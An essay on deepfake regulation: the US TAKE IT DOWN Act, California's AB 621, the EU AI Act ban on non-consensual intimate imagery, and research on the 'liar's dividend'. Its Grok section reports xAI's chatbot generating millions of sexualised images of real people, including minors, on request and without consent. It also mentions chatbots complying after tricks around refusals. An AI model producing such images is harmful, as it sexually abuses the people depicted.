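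They also feared political misuse. In March 2025 Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself, because nobody was treated worse online than he was. Franks's group, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, supported the criminal offence but opposed the removal provision. It argued that dishonest people could exploit the system and that the FTC might enforce it selectively, leaving victims with false hope.

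Supporters replied that a notice needs a signature and a statement of good faith, that it applies only to intimate images, and that platforms already process huge numbers of copyright notices. Voluntary removal had failed Berry for nine months. The Act also protects a platform from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. This protection answers the platform's worry but strengthens the EFF's point, since a platform risks a penalty only by leaving an image up.

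The disagreement depends mainly on which mistake is worse. An intimate image that stays online can do lasting damage, while wrongly removing one is usually a smaller loss unless it is evidence of abuse or part of a news story. The lack of any penalty for false notices is harder to defend, because Congress could have added one without slowing the removal of real abuse. Speed is also a weaker argument for the Act than it may seem, because the most viewed Swift post was gone after 17 hours, well within the 48-hour limit. The duty would probably help people like Berry more, whose images nobody at the platform had bothered to remove.

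### California goes after nudifying apps

In August 2024 David Chiu, the City Attorney of San Francisco, sued the operators of 16 nudifying websites. According to his complaint, some of the most popular sites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. He sued under California's general law against unfair business practices and alleged, among other things, that the sites broke AB 602, the state's 2019 law on sexual deepfakes. He then sponsored AB 621, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan to strengthen that law.

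The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave several reasons why the 2019 law was no longer adequate. Lawmakers had written it with actors and celebrities in mind, at a time when making a fake took considerable skill. It defined the victim as someone who appeared to give a "performance", a term that poorly fits a schoolgirl whose classmate has altered her photograph. It referred to "audiovisual" works, although nudifying apps usually produce still pictures. It also left open the possibility that a minor could consent.

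The 2019 law was also hard to enforce. It did not expressly allow public prosecutors to sue, and under the unfair practices law they could recover only $2,500 for each violation. Many nudifying sites belong to sham companies in places that California's courts cannot reach. Their payment processors and other suppliers are easier to find, but the 2019 law did not mention them.

Under the bill, anyone who runs a "deepfake pornography service" is treated as having created and disclosed the images it makes. The bill presumes that the operator knows the person depicted did not consent, unless the operator can produce that person's written consent. A notice telling users not to undress people without permission is not a defence. A company that supplies such a service is presumed to be helping it knowingly or recklessly if the company receives evidence of violations and does not stop supplying the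 service within 30 days. Prosecutors can seek $25,000 for each violation, or $50,000 if it was malicious. The bill became law in October 2025.

The committee considered two legal objections. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for material that other people provide. The committee thought it probably does not protect a nudifying site, because the site makes the picture itself, but that payment processors and hosts would have to be judged case by case. On free speech, the committee noted that AB 602 appeared never to have faced a court challenge. It also quoted Erwin Chemerinsky's opinion that the Leyva bill, the source of AB 602's consent test, raised no constitutional concern. California Civil Liberties Advocacy, which opposed the bill unless amended, still saw risks for free speech and for companies that provide ordinary services.

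Bauer-Kahan offered an amendment limiting the term "deepfake pornography service" to services whose primary purpose is making such images. This protects general image editors and chatbots from the presumptions about consent, though nine months later a general chatbot was the most notorious tool for making sexualised pictures. A victim could still argue that a general chatbot's maker had knowingly or recklessly helped someone create a fake, but she would have to prove it.

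In the analysis, staff also used the campaigners' vocabulary, writing that sexual assault experts more accurately call non-consensual pornography "image-based sexual abuse". The bill kept the word "pornography".

### Who counted the Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's company, which also owns X. In late December 2025, X users began replying to other people's photographs and asking Grok's account to remove the clothes. The altered pictures then appeared publicly below the originals. Use grew sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 4.4 million images in the following nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

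Three organisations estimated how many of the pictures were sexualised:

| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models classified 525,000 images, and reporters checked a selection | At least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit | 29 December to early January | An AI tool classified a random sample of 20,000, and staff extrapolated to 4.6 million | About 65 percent, or 3 million, were sexualised images of women, men or children |
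| AI Forensics, a European non-profit | 25 December to 1 January | An AI model classified 20,000 images, and a person checked 100 | 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing |

The estimates differ partly because the organisations counted different things. The CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear and, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains, did not look at the requests behind the images, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures Grok invented. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) also treats the figure as an estimate of sexualised images, not of how many people were undressed without consent. The CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images of children rests on 101 in its sample, so the margin of error from chance alone is about a fifth either way.

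*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), which describes research by AI Forensics, gives better evidence about consent. Of 50,000 posts addressed to Grok, about 95 percent were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. In one case, a teenager had asked for a harmless picture of herself, and other users then asked Grok to show her in a tiny bikini and in a sexual pose. Grok produced both. Public figures appeared in only 6 percent of the pictures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

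X first blamed its users. TechSpot quoted a spokesperson who warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account that blamed "lapses in safeguards". On 8 January X limited image generation on the account to paying users, and the number of pictures fell considerably. About a week later it blocked requests to put real people in revealing clothing. Neither change applied to Grok's separate app and website. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

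The figures support the argument for holding toolmakers responsible. X's users could now make such pictures free of charge, in a single reply, and Musk had publicised the feature. There is no reason to think that they became many times more malicious in a week. The fall after 8 January also suggests that the company could have prevented much of the abuse.

### How the ban reached the AI Act

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. According to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the package was meant to solve practical problems and reduce the burden of regulation. It did not include a ban on nudifying systems. However, Article 5 of the Act already listed prohibited uses of AI, and the Act was open for amendment, so a government that wanted a ban only had to add a point to that list.

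Spain proposed such a ban in January 2026. According to the Spanish government's statement *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (La Moncloa, 2026), the Grok images were the reason for the proposal, and France supported it. Stieffatre reported in *France and Spain want to amend AI Act* that, in a Council working document of 11 February, both countries proposed to ban AI systems "intended to generate" sexually explicit content in violation of a person's "dignity, sexual integrity or consent". That wording would have covered nudifying apps but probably not Grok, because xAI could say it had built Grok for other purposes.

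Member states commented again later that month, in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Spain had rewritten its proposal to cover systems that create "the false appearance" that someone was in an intimate or private situation, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It called the ban a "red line" and named Grok, although its note dated the images to December 2024, a year too early. Spain's new draft no longer depended on the provider's intent, but it again made deception part of what was banned.

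France kept a narrower test and proposed to ban systems "designed to generate" such material. It argued that criminal law mostly applies after the event and cannot keep these systems off the market. This is the clearest argument in the document for regulating tools as well as people.

Other governments worried more about procedure than about the principle. Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the package. Ireland was in favour but asked for careful drafting, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law. Finland opposed adding new prohibitions, because companies needed to know their obligations well before August 2026.

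Cyprus, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, then included the ban in the final draft of the Council's position. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* reported that Germany and Slovakia supported the ban. The Council agreed its position on 13 March. Parliament adopted its own ban, and Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* noted that both versions tried to exempt systems with adequate safeguards.

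Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May 2026. La Moncloa presented it as the result of Spain's proposal, while Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the ban a key part of Parliament's mandate in a statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The evidence that the Grok scandal influenced the ban is strong, because Spain cited the scandal in the negotiations. Campaigners helped publicize the scale of the images, but Spain did not mention them in its comment.

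### Sexual violence in the recitals, product safety in the rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, gives its reasons for the ban in recitals 10 to 12. Recital 10 does not name Grok but refers to the "widespread use" of systems that generate intimate material without consent. Recital 11 states that such material "constitutes sexual violence and abuse against individuals, in particular women", and that the systems "enable abuse at scale".

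Campaigners had used similar language. Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the CCDH, told the New York Times that the Grok images were "industrial-scale abuse of women and girls". Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, called on the Commission to protect people from "this kind of violence". The drafters did not necessarily borrow from either of them, since the EU's 2024 directive had already treated the sharing of sexual deepfakes as violence against women. The recital also uses its own term, "non-consensual intimate material", instead of "image-based sexual abuse". But it describes the wrong in essentially the same way that feminist campaigners had since the dispute over "revenge porn".

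Recital 12 describes the remedy in terms of engineering and product safety. Its possible safeguards include cleaning training data, training a model to refuse requests, filtering what it produces and responding to reports of misuse. According to recital 11, a man who uses an app to make a fake nude of a colleague has committed sexual violence, but the test under the ban is whether the company that sold the app took reasonable precautions. This division is sensible because fines under the AI Act suit companies better than private individuals.

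The rules are in two new points of Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, a standard that closely follows EU data protection law. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Spain's February draft required a false appearance and significant harm. The final text dropped both requirements, so the rules can apply even if no viewer was deceived and no injury is proven.

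Both points applied from 2 December 2026. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower figure.

### Applying the provider test

A provider, the AI Act's term for whoever supplies an AI system, breaks the ban if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. That covers the ordinary nudifying app. A provider with other purposes can also break it, if three conditions hold together:

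- the design, training, capabilities or features of the system make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome";
- users can get that outcome without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

If a company offered a chatbot in the EU today that undressed people as readily as Grok did in early January 2026, a regulator would have a good case against it, provided the pictures showed intimate parts. Such output would be foreseeable, especially for a company that had already sold a mode for sexual content, as xAI had done since August 2025. It would also be reproducible, because users needed only "simple and straightforward" prompts, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated*, and did not have to modify anything. A filter that failed on plain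 requests would hardly be reliable, and limiting the feature to paying users would not correct the misuse.

A chatbot that refuses such requests but complies after an elaborate trick is a harder case. Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, including when users try foreseeable ways around them. A single successful trick would therefore not put the provider in breach, but ignoring reports of it for months might.

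The test is harder to apply to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. The developer cannot monitor how people use their copies or withdraw them. Recital 12 therefore makes corrective measures depend on how the developer releases the system, and gives open-source release as an example. The developer's main chance to comply is before publication, by removing nude images from the training data or training the model to refuse.

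Much then depends on what counts as significant technical modification. If a user can disable the filter by deleting one line of code, the developer has probably not done enough. If someone has to retrain the model on thousands of nude pictures, whoever does so and distributes the result as a nudifying app becomes the provider of a banned system. Small add-on files that teach a model new subjects fall between these two cases. They take some skill to make, but a user with almost none can download and load one in minutes, and the regulation does not specify whether the maker's effort or the user's determines if the modification is significant.

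A developer who publishes only a model's parameters might also argue that the ban does not apply. The ban covers AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. A model usually needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A company that puts the same model into an app would still be covered.

The AI Act's ban on use covers deployers who use a system to make such material, but the Act does not count someone as a deployer when the use is personal and non-professional. A boy who uses an app at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate therefore does not break the ban, and the 2024 directive does not require member states to punish him unless he publishes the picture. The company that supplied the app can be fined even if he never shows the picture to anyone.

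### What the realism limit leaves out

The ban covers only realistic depictions, but its test for realism differs from that of the American TAKE IT DOWN Act. Under recital 12, the material must show the person's face, voice or body in a credible, lifelike way, but the setting may be absurd and the body need not match the person's real one. The ban would cover a convincing nude of a woman on the moon or a lifelike fake with a label across it. Under the American law, the absurd setting or the label could help the defendant. The European ban also covers sound, including a cloned voice in a fake recording of someone having sex.

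The ban does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies or pictures of people who cannot be identified. A crude sexual drawing of a named pupil can still humiliate her, but banning every system that could draw one would ban nearly all image generators.

The exclusion of partial nudity matters more, because it may leave much of the material in the scandal that led to the ban outside it. Recital 12 leaves out realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity, so most pictures of women in bikinis are lawful for the toolmaker. Many Grok users had asked for such pictures, and the estimates of 1.8 and 3 million both included them. The ban would probably cover some of the Grok pictures, because the recital counts exposed buttocks as intimate parts and Grok also dressed women in transparent tape or dental floss. None of the three counts separated these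 from ordinary swimwear.

The line falls there because clothes shops use AI to show customers how a swimsuit would look on them, and a ban on all revealing clothing would affect those shops too. The recital gives such try-on services as an example of lawful use. But the women on X had objected that they never gave permission, and one of them said so under the altered picture of herself. By that standard, a stranger who adds a bikini to a woman's photograph also wrongs her, and in Europe she must rely on other laws, such as those on privacy and data protection, to complain.

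## The warning that no one would believe recordings any more

Campaigners against sexual deepfakes stressed consent, while other critics worried that people would stop believing recordings of any kind. This worry predates the word "deepfake". A few weeks before the 2016 US election, the technologist Aviv Ovadya gave a talk about misinformation on social media, titled "Infocalypse", to colleagues in the San Francisco area, according to Art of the Prank's *Aviv Ovadya and the Coming "Infocalypse"*, which reposts a BuzzFeed profile of him.

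By spring 2018 Ovadya had added fabricated audio and video to his warning. In *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, Ovadya (2018) now spelled the word "infopocalypse" and defined it as "a catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas". He asked whether civilisation would suffer more if everyone believed lies or if no one believed anything. He wanted systems to monitor misinformation, review boards for AI research like those in medicine, technology to prove when and where a video was filmed, and platforms that stopped rewarding falsehood, but he did not ask for a ban.

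That July the law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) posted a draft of *Deep Fakes*, which the California Law Review published in 2019. They listed many harms, from blackmail to riots, and one they considered different in kind, the "liar's dividend". This is the advantage someone gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake.

### The argument step by step

The warning combines four claims:

1. AI will produce fakes that people cannot tell from real recordings, and detection software will not keep up.
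2. People will therefore believe some fakes and doubt some real recordings.
3. Anyone whom a real recording incriminates will exploit this doubt by calling the recording a fake.
4. Public debate needs some agreed facts, so it will break down.

In support of the first claim, *Deep Fakes* describes generative adversarial networks, the leading technique of the time. One neural network produces a fake, and another judges how closely it resembles real examples. The first network uses that judgment to improve its next fake. A good detector can therefore help forgers, who can train against it. Chesney and Citron also quoted Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, who thought that software able to tell real from fake conclusively was decades away.

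For the third claim to hold, people only need to have heard that good fakes exist. Chesney and Citron concluded that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, so their own warning could make the problem worse. Citron (2019) therefore told Congress in her *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* that any public education about deepfakes must also warn people about false denials.

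The second claim is in some tension with itself, because a liar cannot dismiss a real video as fake if the public believes every video. But people can both believe fakes and doubt real recordings if they accept the recordings that suit them and doubt those that do not. Chesney and Citron expected this, citing research on how people favour information that fits their existing beliefs.

### What a recording is worth

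Two philosophers tried to say exactly what society would lose if people stopped believing recordings. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, began with testimony, meaning what people learn from what others tell them. Recordings make testimony more reliable in two ways. They correct it after the event, as when a White House tape showed that Richard Nixon had lied about Watergate. They also discourage lying, because a witness to a public event knows that someone may have filmed it. Rini thought this second effect was more important.

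Rini expected a series of public disputes in which a politician calls a recording fake and experts argue over it for weeks. Even if the recording turned out to be real, viewers would wonder about the next one. Eventually a video would be no better as evidence than a painting, which is only as reliable as the person who made it. Witnesses would then have less reason to be careful. She considered this a more serious danger than people believing fakes.

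Don Fallis reached a similar conclusion by treating a video as a signal that carries information. If fakes become cheap, he told Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), videos and photographs would be "no more probative, than a drawing". Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how the loss works:

*odds after seeing the video = odds before × (chance of such a video if the event happened ÷ chance of such a video if it did not)*

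Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a minister took a bribe. If he did, there is a 50 percent chance that a video of it would surface. If he did not, there is a 0.1 percent chance that someone would fake one. Seeing a video raises the probability of guilt to about 98 percent. If the chance of a fake rises to 10 percent, the same video raises it to only about 36 percent. The viewer learns much less from the video, even though nobody has deceived her and it may well be real.

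The example also suggests that people could still rely on some recordings. Fakes are more likely from some sources than others, so a video from a careful news organisation can remain strong evidence even as an anonymous clip becomes weak evidence.

### Objections to the apocalypse

Habgood-Coote (2023) made a broader argument of this kind in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*. In his view, people have never been able to rely on the camera alone. They also rely on social practices in which professionals who tamper with pictures lose their reputations. Deceptive deepfakes break the rules of those practices, but so do misleading edits and old footage with a false caption, so he argued that the harm is a matter of degree. He noted that Fallis's account also implies a loss that is a matter of degree, and so gives little support to the idea that society will lose touch with a common reality.

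He also showed that the fear is old. After the 1869 trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. After the Paris Commune of 1871, Eugène Appert sold pictures of atrocities that he had made by putting the heads of real Communards on actors' bodies. American newspapers routinely altered photographs in the late nineteenth century. The practice declined, without any detection technology, after news photographers made honesty part of their professional identity.

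Rini had anticipated the comparison with older photographs. She replied that moving pictures grip viewers more than still ones do, and that machine learning lets a forger answer challenges, such as a sceptic's request for a second recording from another angle. Doing this with Photoshop would have taken a great deal of work.

Some of Habgood-Coote's evidence is now out of date. He stressed that a convincing deepfake needed a large stock of images and often a skilled impersonator, neither of which users of current generators need. He also pointed to a clumsy 2022 fake of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) also disputed the claims of Fallis and Rini, and argued that the technology was poorly suited to making believable political misinformation.

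The argument about social practices does not depend on the quality of the fakes. Its weakness is that professional norms restrain people with a reputation to lose, and anonymous posters have none. The loss of trust therefore mostly hurts people without an institution behind them, such as a bystander who films a police beating.

WITNESS is a human rights organisation that trains people to document abuses on video. From 2018, its advice on deepfakes was "prepare, don't panic". Its director, Sam Gregory, accepted the theory of the liar's dividend and argued that exaggerated warnings add to the problem, because they help governments to dismiss genuine footage and shift the burden of proof onto those who filmed it. WITNESS wanted journalists and activists outside the United States and Europe to have access to forensic help, and it raised the same concern in its work on platform standards.

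### Can people tell, and what do they do if they cannot?

Strong evidence supports the claim that people are poor at spotting fakes. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies with about 86,000 participants, who were right 55.5 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, which was within the margin of error. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, cites a study in which people also overestimated their own skill. Many of these experiments used fakes that look crude today, so the results probably overstate how well people can spot current ones.

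People did slightly better in a newer test, a 2025 study by Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. More than 12,500 participants made about 287,000 judgments of real and AI-generated pictures and were right 62 percent of the time. They were taking a quiz and expected fakes, whereas someone scrolling through a feed has less reason to look closely. The study tested only still images.

Detection software has not removed the problem either. Researchers built a test called Deepfake-Eval-2024 from fakes that people had encountered online that year. Leading open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower on it than on older laboratory tests. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Chesney and Citron were right to expect a lag, although the analysts' results suggest that careful examination still works when someone has the time and money for it.

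It is less clear what people do when they are unsure. The best-known early experiment used BuzzFeed's 2018 video of Barack Obama, in which he appears to insult Donald Trump. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain either one of two short clips or the full video, which revealed the trick. Across the whole sample, about one person in six believed that Obama had said the words, a third were uncertain, and half were not deceived. People who saw the short clips were more often uncertain, and uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less. These results support the idea that deepfakes produce more doubt than false belief. They are weak evidence about trust in recordings generally, because the study measured trust in news on social media, where some distrust is reasonable.

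In a study first circulated in 2021, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented invented scandals to 5,750 Americans as a deepfake video, an audio recording or a text headline. Up to half believed the deepfakes, but about as many believed the same stories as audio or text. This is evidence against the view that video is especially deceptive, at least with the technology of that time.

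A second part of the experiment is better evidence for the liar's dividend. When participants sorted real videos of politicians from fake ones, party loyalty greatly affected their accuracy on the real videos but had no effect on the fakes. So partisans were already inclined to dismiss real footage depending on which politician it showed.

John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found that telling people about deepfakes did not help them identify manipulated political videos, but made them more likely to call real ones fake. Chesney and Citron had predicted four years earlier that public education would have this effect.

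Evidence since modern generators appeared is more mixed. In an experiment that Filipe Campante and colleagues reported in 2025, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung showed some of its readers how hard it is to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones. Their concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1. Yet they visited its website 2.5 percent more often in the following days, and after five months they were less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions. People who trusted all news a little less relied more on a source with a reputation. Habgood-Coote would expect roughly this result, though these readers already had a newspaper they valued.

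Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) tested a different fear, that a fake does harm even when people know it is fake. Their participants watched a deepfake of a person admitting to wrongdoing, and some first received a warning that it was fake. Many of those who believed the warning still let the video influence their judgment of the person. A fake can therefore influence people who don't believe it, but the argument about trust in recordings is only about whether people believe them.

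### Does crying "fake" work?

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician and then read an invented response from him. In some versions he called the story misinformation and either said that nobody could know what was true or attacked his opponents for spreading it.

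Both denials raised support for the politician compared with silence or an apology, and they worked among members of different parties. They worked when people had read about the scandal, but largely failed when people had watched a video of it, which was the kind of evidence that Chesney and Citron were most worried about. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

This is the strongest experimental evidence against the warning, but it is also the most likely to be out of date, because the data predate the common use of realistic video generators. A viewer who thought in 2021 that a video was too hard to fake has less reason to think so in 2026.

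### Real recordings that people called fake

People denied recordings before deepfakes made such denials plausible. Citron noted that President Trump had questioned both the tape in which he boasted of grabbing women and his television interview about firing the FBI director. In 2018 a reporter released a recording of Junichi Fukuda, a senior Japanese finance official, sexually harassing her. He said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he heard his own voice only through his body. As Rini recounts, the public did not believe him and he soon resigned.

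The most serious early case came from Gabon. In late 2018, after President Ali Bongo had suffered a stroke and disappeared from public view, his government released a video of him. Some opponents said it was a deepfake, and the accusation contributed to a failed coup a week later. Bongo later reappeared, and the video was probably genuine. The case does not quite fit the liar's dividend, since the people who called the video fake were not trying to escape blame and may have believed what they said.

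Later examples fit better:

- **Tesla, 2023.** In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that Elon Musk had made recorded remarks about the safety of its driver-assistance system, because he is a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify about the remarks.
- **Tamil Nadu, 2023.** Palanivel Thiagarajan, the Indian state's finance minister, said that two audio clips in which he appeared to accuse members of his own party of corruption were fabrications. Experts consulted by the news site Rest of World could not settle the first clip but judged the second authentic.
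- **Detroit, 2024.** Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was the work of AI. Journalists and people in the crowd had taken many other pictures of it.
- **The White House, 2025.** After a video showed someone throwing a bag from a White House window, Trump told reporters that it was probably AI, although his staff had already indicated that it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

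In each of these cases, someone could check the claim against other footage, expert analysis or a witness under oath. This is because such lists include a denial only after somebody has shown that the recording was real. If a denial succeeds, people treat the recording as fake or disputed, and nobody counts the case. The known cases therefore show that people, including those in power, try the tactic, but not how often it works.

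Experiments lasting minutes or months cannot show whether public debate will break down. The evidence so far suggests that people are bad at spotting fakes and quick to doubt real footage that hurts their own side, but still willing to rely on sources they know. The situation is worse than in 2017, but still some way from a breakdown.

### From the law review to Congress

The idea reached Congress within a year of the first draft. Representative Adam Schiff opened the House Intelligence Committee's hearing on 13 June 2019 by recalling his fear, during the Russian hacking of 2016, that forged documents would appear among the stolen ones. He then told members about "the so-called 'liar's dividend'", according to the hearing transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). He probably got the phrase from Citron, who was one of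 the four witnesses.

The witnesses mostly asked for knowledge and tools. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, wanted the government to measure the technology's progress and spend more on detection. David Doermann, who had run a detection programme at the military research agency DARPA, wanted individuals and reporters to have detectors and manipulated media to carry warning labels. He compared the problem to spam, which people can control but never eliminate. He had once lain awake worrying that an adversary could fabricate a whole event, with pictures from several angles and matching text. Fabricated corroboration of this kind also troubled Rini.

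Citron began with the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist. After Ayyub wrote a provocative article, someone put her face into a sex video, and she received rape threats and had to go offline. Citron's proposed remedy also concerned harm to individuals. According to *California's "Deepfake" Bill is a Bad Omen* (Wachob, 2019), Citron told the committee that she was developing a model statute against "harmful false impersonation". That offence would require harm, falsity and the imitation of someone, so it would cover Ayyub's case but not a general loss of trust or a politician who lies about a real tape.

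Even this narrow approach met resistance. Citron also said that platforms should have taken down the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi. Representative Jim Himes replied that this was one of the more frightening things he had heard that morning, because a satirical magazine might publish the same clip. Wachob reported the exchange with approval. Wachob's employer, the Institute for Free Speech, opposes restrictions on political speech. Citron herself told the committee that "law has a modest role to play", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *House holds hearing on "deepfakes" and artificial intelligence amid national security concerns*.

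Congress took the steps Clark had asked for rather than passing the law Citron was drafting. In December 2019 it passed a defence act that included the intelligence committees' annual bill. The act required the Director of National Intelligence to report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes and to notify Congress of any aimed at American elections. It also authorised up to $5 million in prizes for detection technology. A year later the IOGAN Act directed two federal science agencies to support research on detecting synthetic media, and the next defence act required the Department of Homeland Security to report on digital forgeries every year for five years.

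The timing and the committee's role suggest that the hearing contributed. It was probably not the only cause, since DARPA had been paying for detection research for years and senators had their own bill requiring reports. The day before the hearing, Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a broader proposal, the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, which was meant to restrict the technology and require disclosure. It died in committee, according to LegiScan's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2019).

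### Why there was so little to prohibit

A law against the liar's dividend would have to punish people for falsely calling a real recording fake. In the United States, such a law would almost certainly fail. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and held that falsity alone does not remove constitutional protection. A politician's denial of a scandal is also political speech, which courts protect most strongly. And some denials are sincere, as those in Gabon may have been. Courts have better tools for dealing with witnesses who lie under oath, as Tesla's case shows, but those tools are older than deepfakes and do not depend on them.

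*Deep Fakes* rejects a general ban on fakes because most of them do no harm. A ban would cover routine editing, art and satire, and would let officials decide which falsehoods about themselves to prosecute. Chesney and Citron thought that narrower laws against fraud, defamation of private people, incitement and impersonation of officials could survive. For platforms, they mainly proposed making Section 230 immunity conditional on taking reasonable steps against illegal uses. These rules protect particular victims, or the public against particular dangers, rather than trust in recordings in general.

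The remaining remedies, such as education, detection and proof of origin, prohibit nothing, but they have side effects too. Education can increase the liar's dividend. Proof of origin can harm honest material that lacks it. One 2023 experiment summarised in CNTI's *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes* found that incomplete information about a file's history could lower people's trust in accurate media. Chesney and Citron feared a more drastic response, in which people record their whole lives to prove what they did not do.

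The warning was broad, which made it hard to turn into law but probably helped it spread among experts. Philosophers, intelligence officials, journalists and human rights workers all rely on recordings, and each group could see how the warning applied to its own work. It also lasted without successful political deepfakes, because doubt alone was enough to prove it right. State legislators, however, needed an offender, a victim and an act, and Goldberg found that their hearings hardly mentioned the liar's dividend.

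Lawmakers could still use the warning to explain why a law was urgent. When California enacted AB 730, its 2019 law on deceptive recordings of election candidates, *New Election Integrity Measure Signed into Law*, from Assemblymember Marc Berman's office, cited the House hearing and used the phrase "the liar's dividend" for the dismissal of real events as fake. Its main foreign example was the Bongo video from Gabon. But AB 730 applies only to manipulated media, and the Bongo video was probably real. A California candidate in the same position would have had no claim under the law against people who called his video a fake.

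## Deepfakes as a threat to elections

Legislators found little to prohibit in a general loss of trust, but elections were easier to write laws for because they have a fixed date, candidates who can sue, and campaigns that already follow advertising rules. Supporters of a law argue that convincing fakes of candidates will become common as the tools improve, that some voters will believe them, and that some of those voters will change their vote or stay at home. They expect a fake released in the last days of a campaign to do the most damage, because nobody will have time to expose it. They therefore want the law to ban such fakes shortly before polling day, or at least require a label.

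The argument for laws against election deepfakes depends on fakes being common, fakes changing votes, and a law being able to stop them. Even if fakes were common, they could change few votes if voters recognized them or had already made up their minds. And if they did change votes, a law could still fail to stop them if the people making them lived abroad or hid their names.

### Texas and California in 2019

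Texas passed the first law, SB 751. Senator Bryan Hughes told a committee in April 2019 that voters normally judge for themselves whether something they read is reliable, and that the new technology could make this almost impossible. The law made it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. *States Legislating Against Digital Deception* (Goldberg, 2025), a study of the hearings behind ten state laws, reports that two committees discussed the bill for a total of 22 minutes.

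California's AB 730 began as a bill about voter registration. Marc Berman introduced it in February 2019 to keep records confidential for people who register before they can vote, as the California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's *AB 730 (Berman)* (2019) explains. The Assembly passed that version, but in June, while the bill was in the Senate, Berman replaced its text with a ban on deceptive recordings of candidates.

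In May 2019, someone slowed down real footage of Nancy Pelosi so that she seemed to slur her words, and people shared it with posts suggesting she was drunk. The edit needed no AI. *Berman Introduces Legislation to Combat Nefarious ‘Deepfakes,’ Protect Election Integrity*, from the Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman, cites the video, which had more than three million views, as evidence that even a crude edit can do harm and that deepfakes must be "even more threatening".

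The Pelosi video was probably the immediate prompt, but Berman had other reasons to act. He had already introduced AB 602, his bill on sexual deepfakes. In 2018 Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, had urged California legislators to get candidates to agree not to make or share fake videos. Berman also had an older law to build on. In 1997 a candidate in Illinois had printed a brochure showing a bill-signing ceremony with his face pasted over someone else's. California responded the next year with the Truth in Political Advertising Act, which required a disclosure on campaign photographs doctored in this way. AB 730 replaced that act and extended the disclosure requirement to audio and video.

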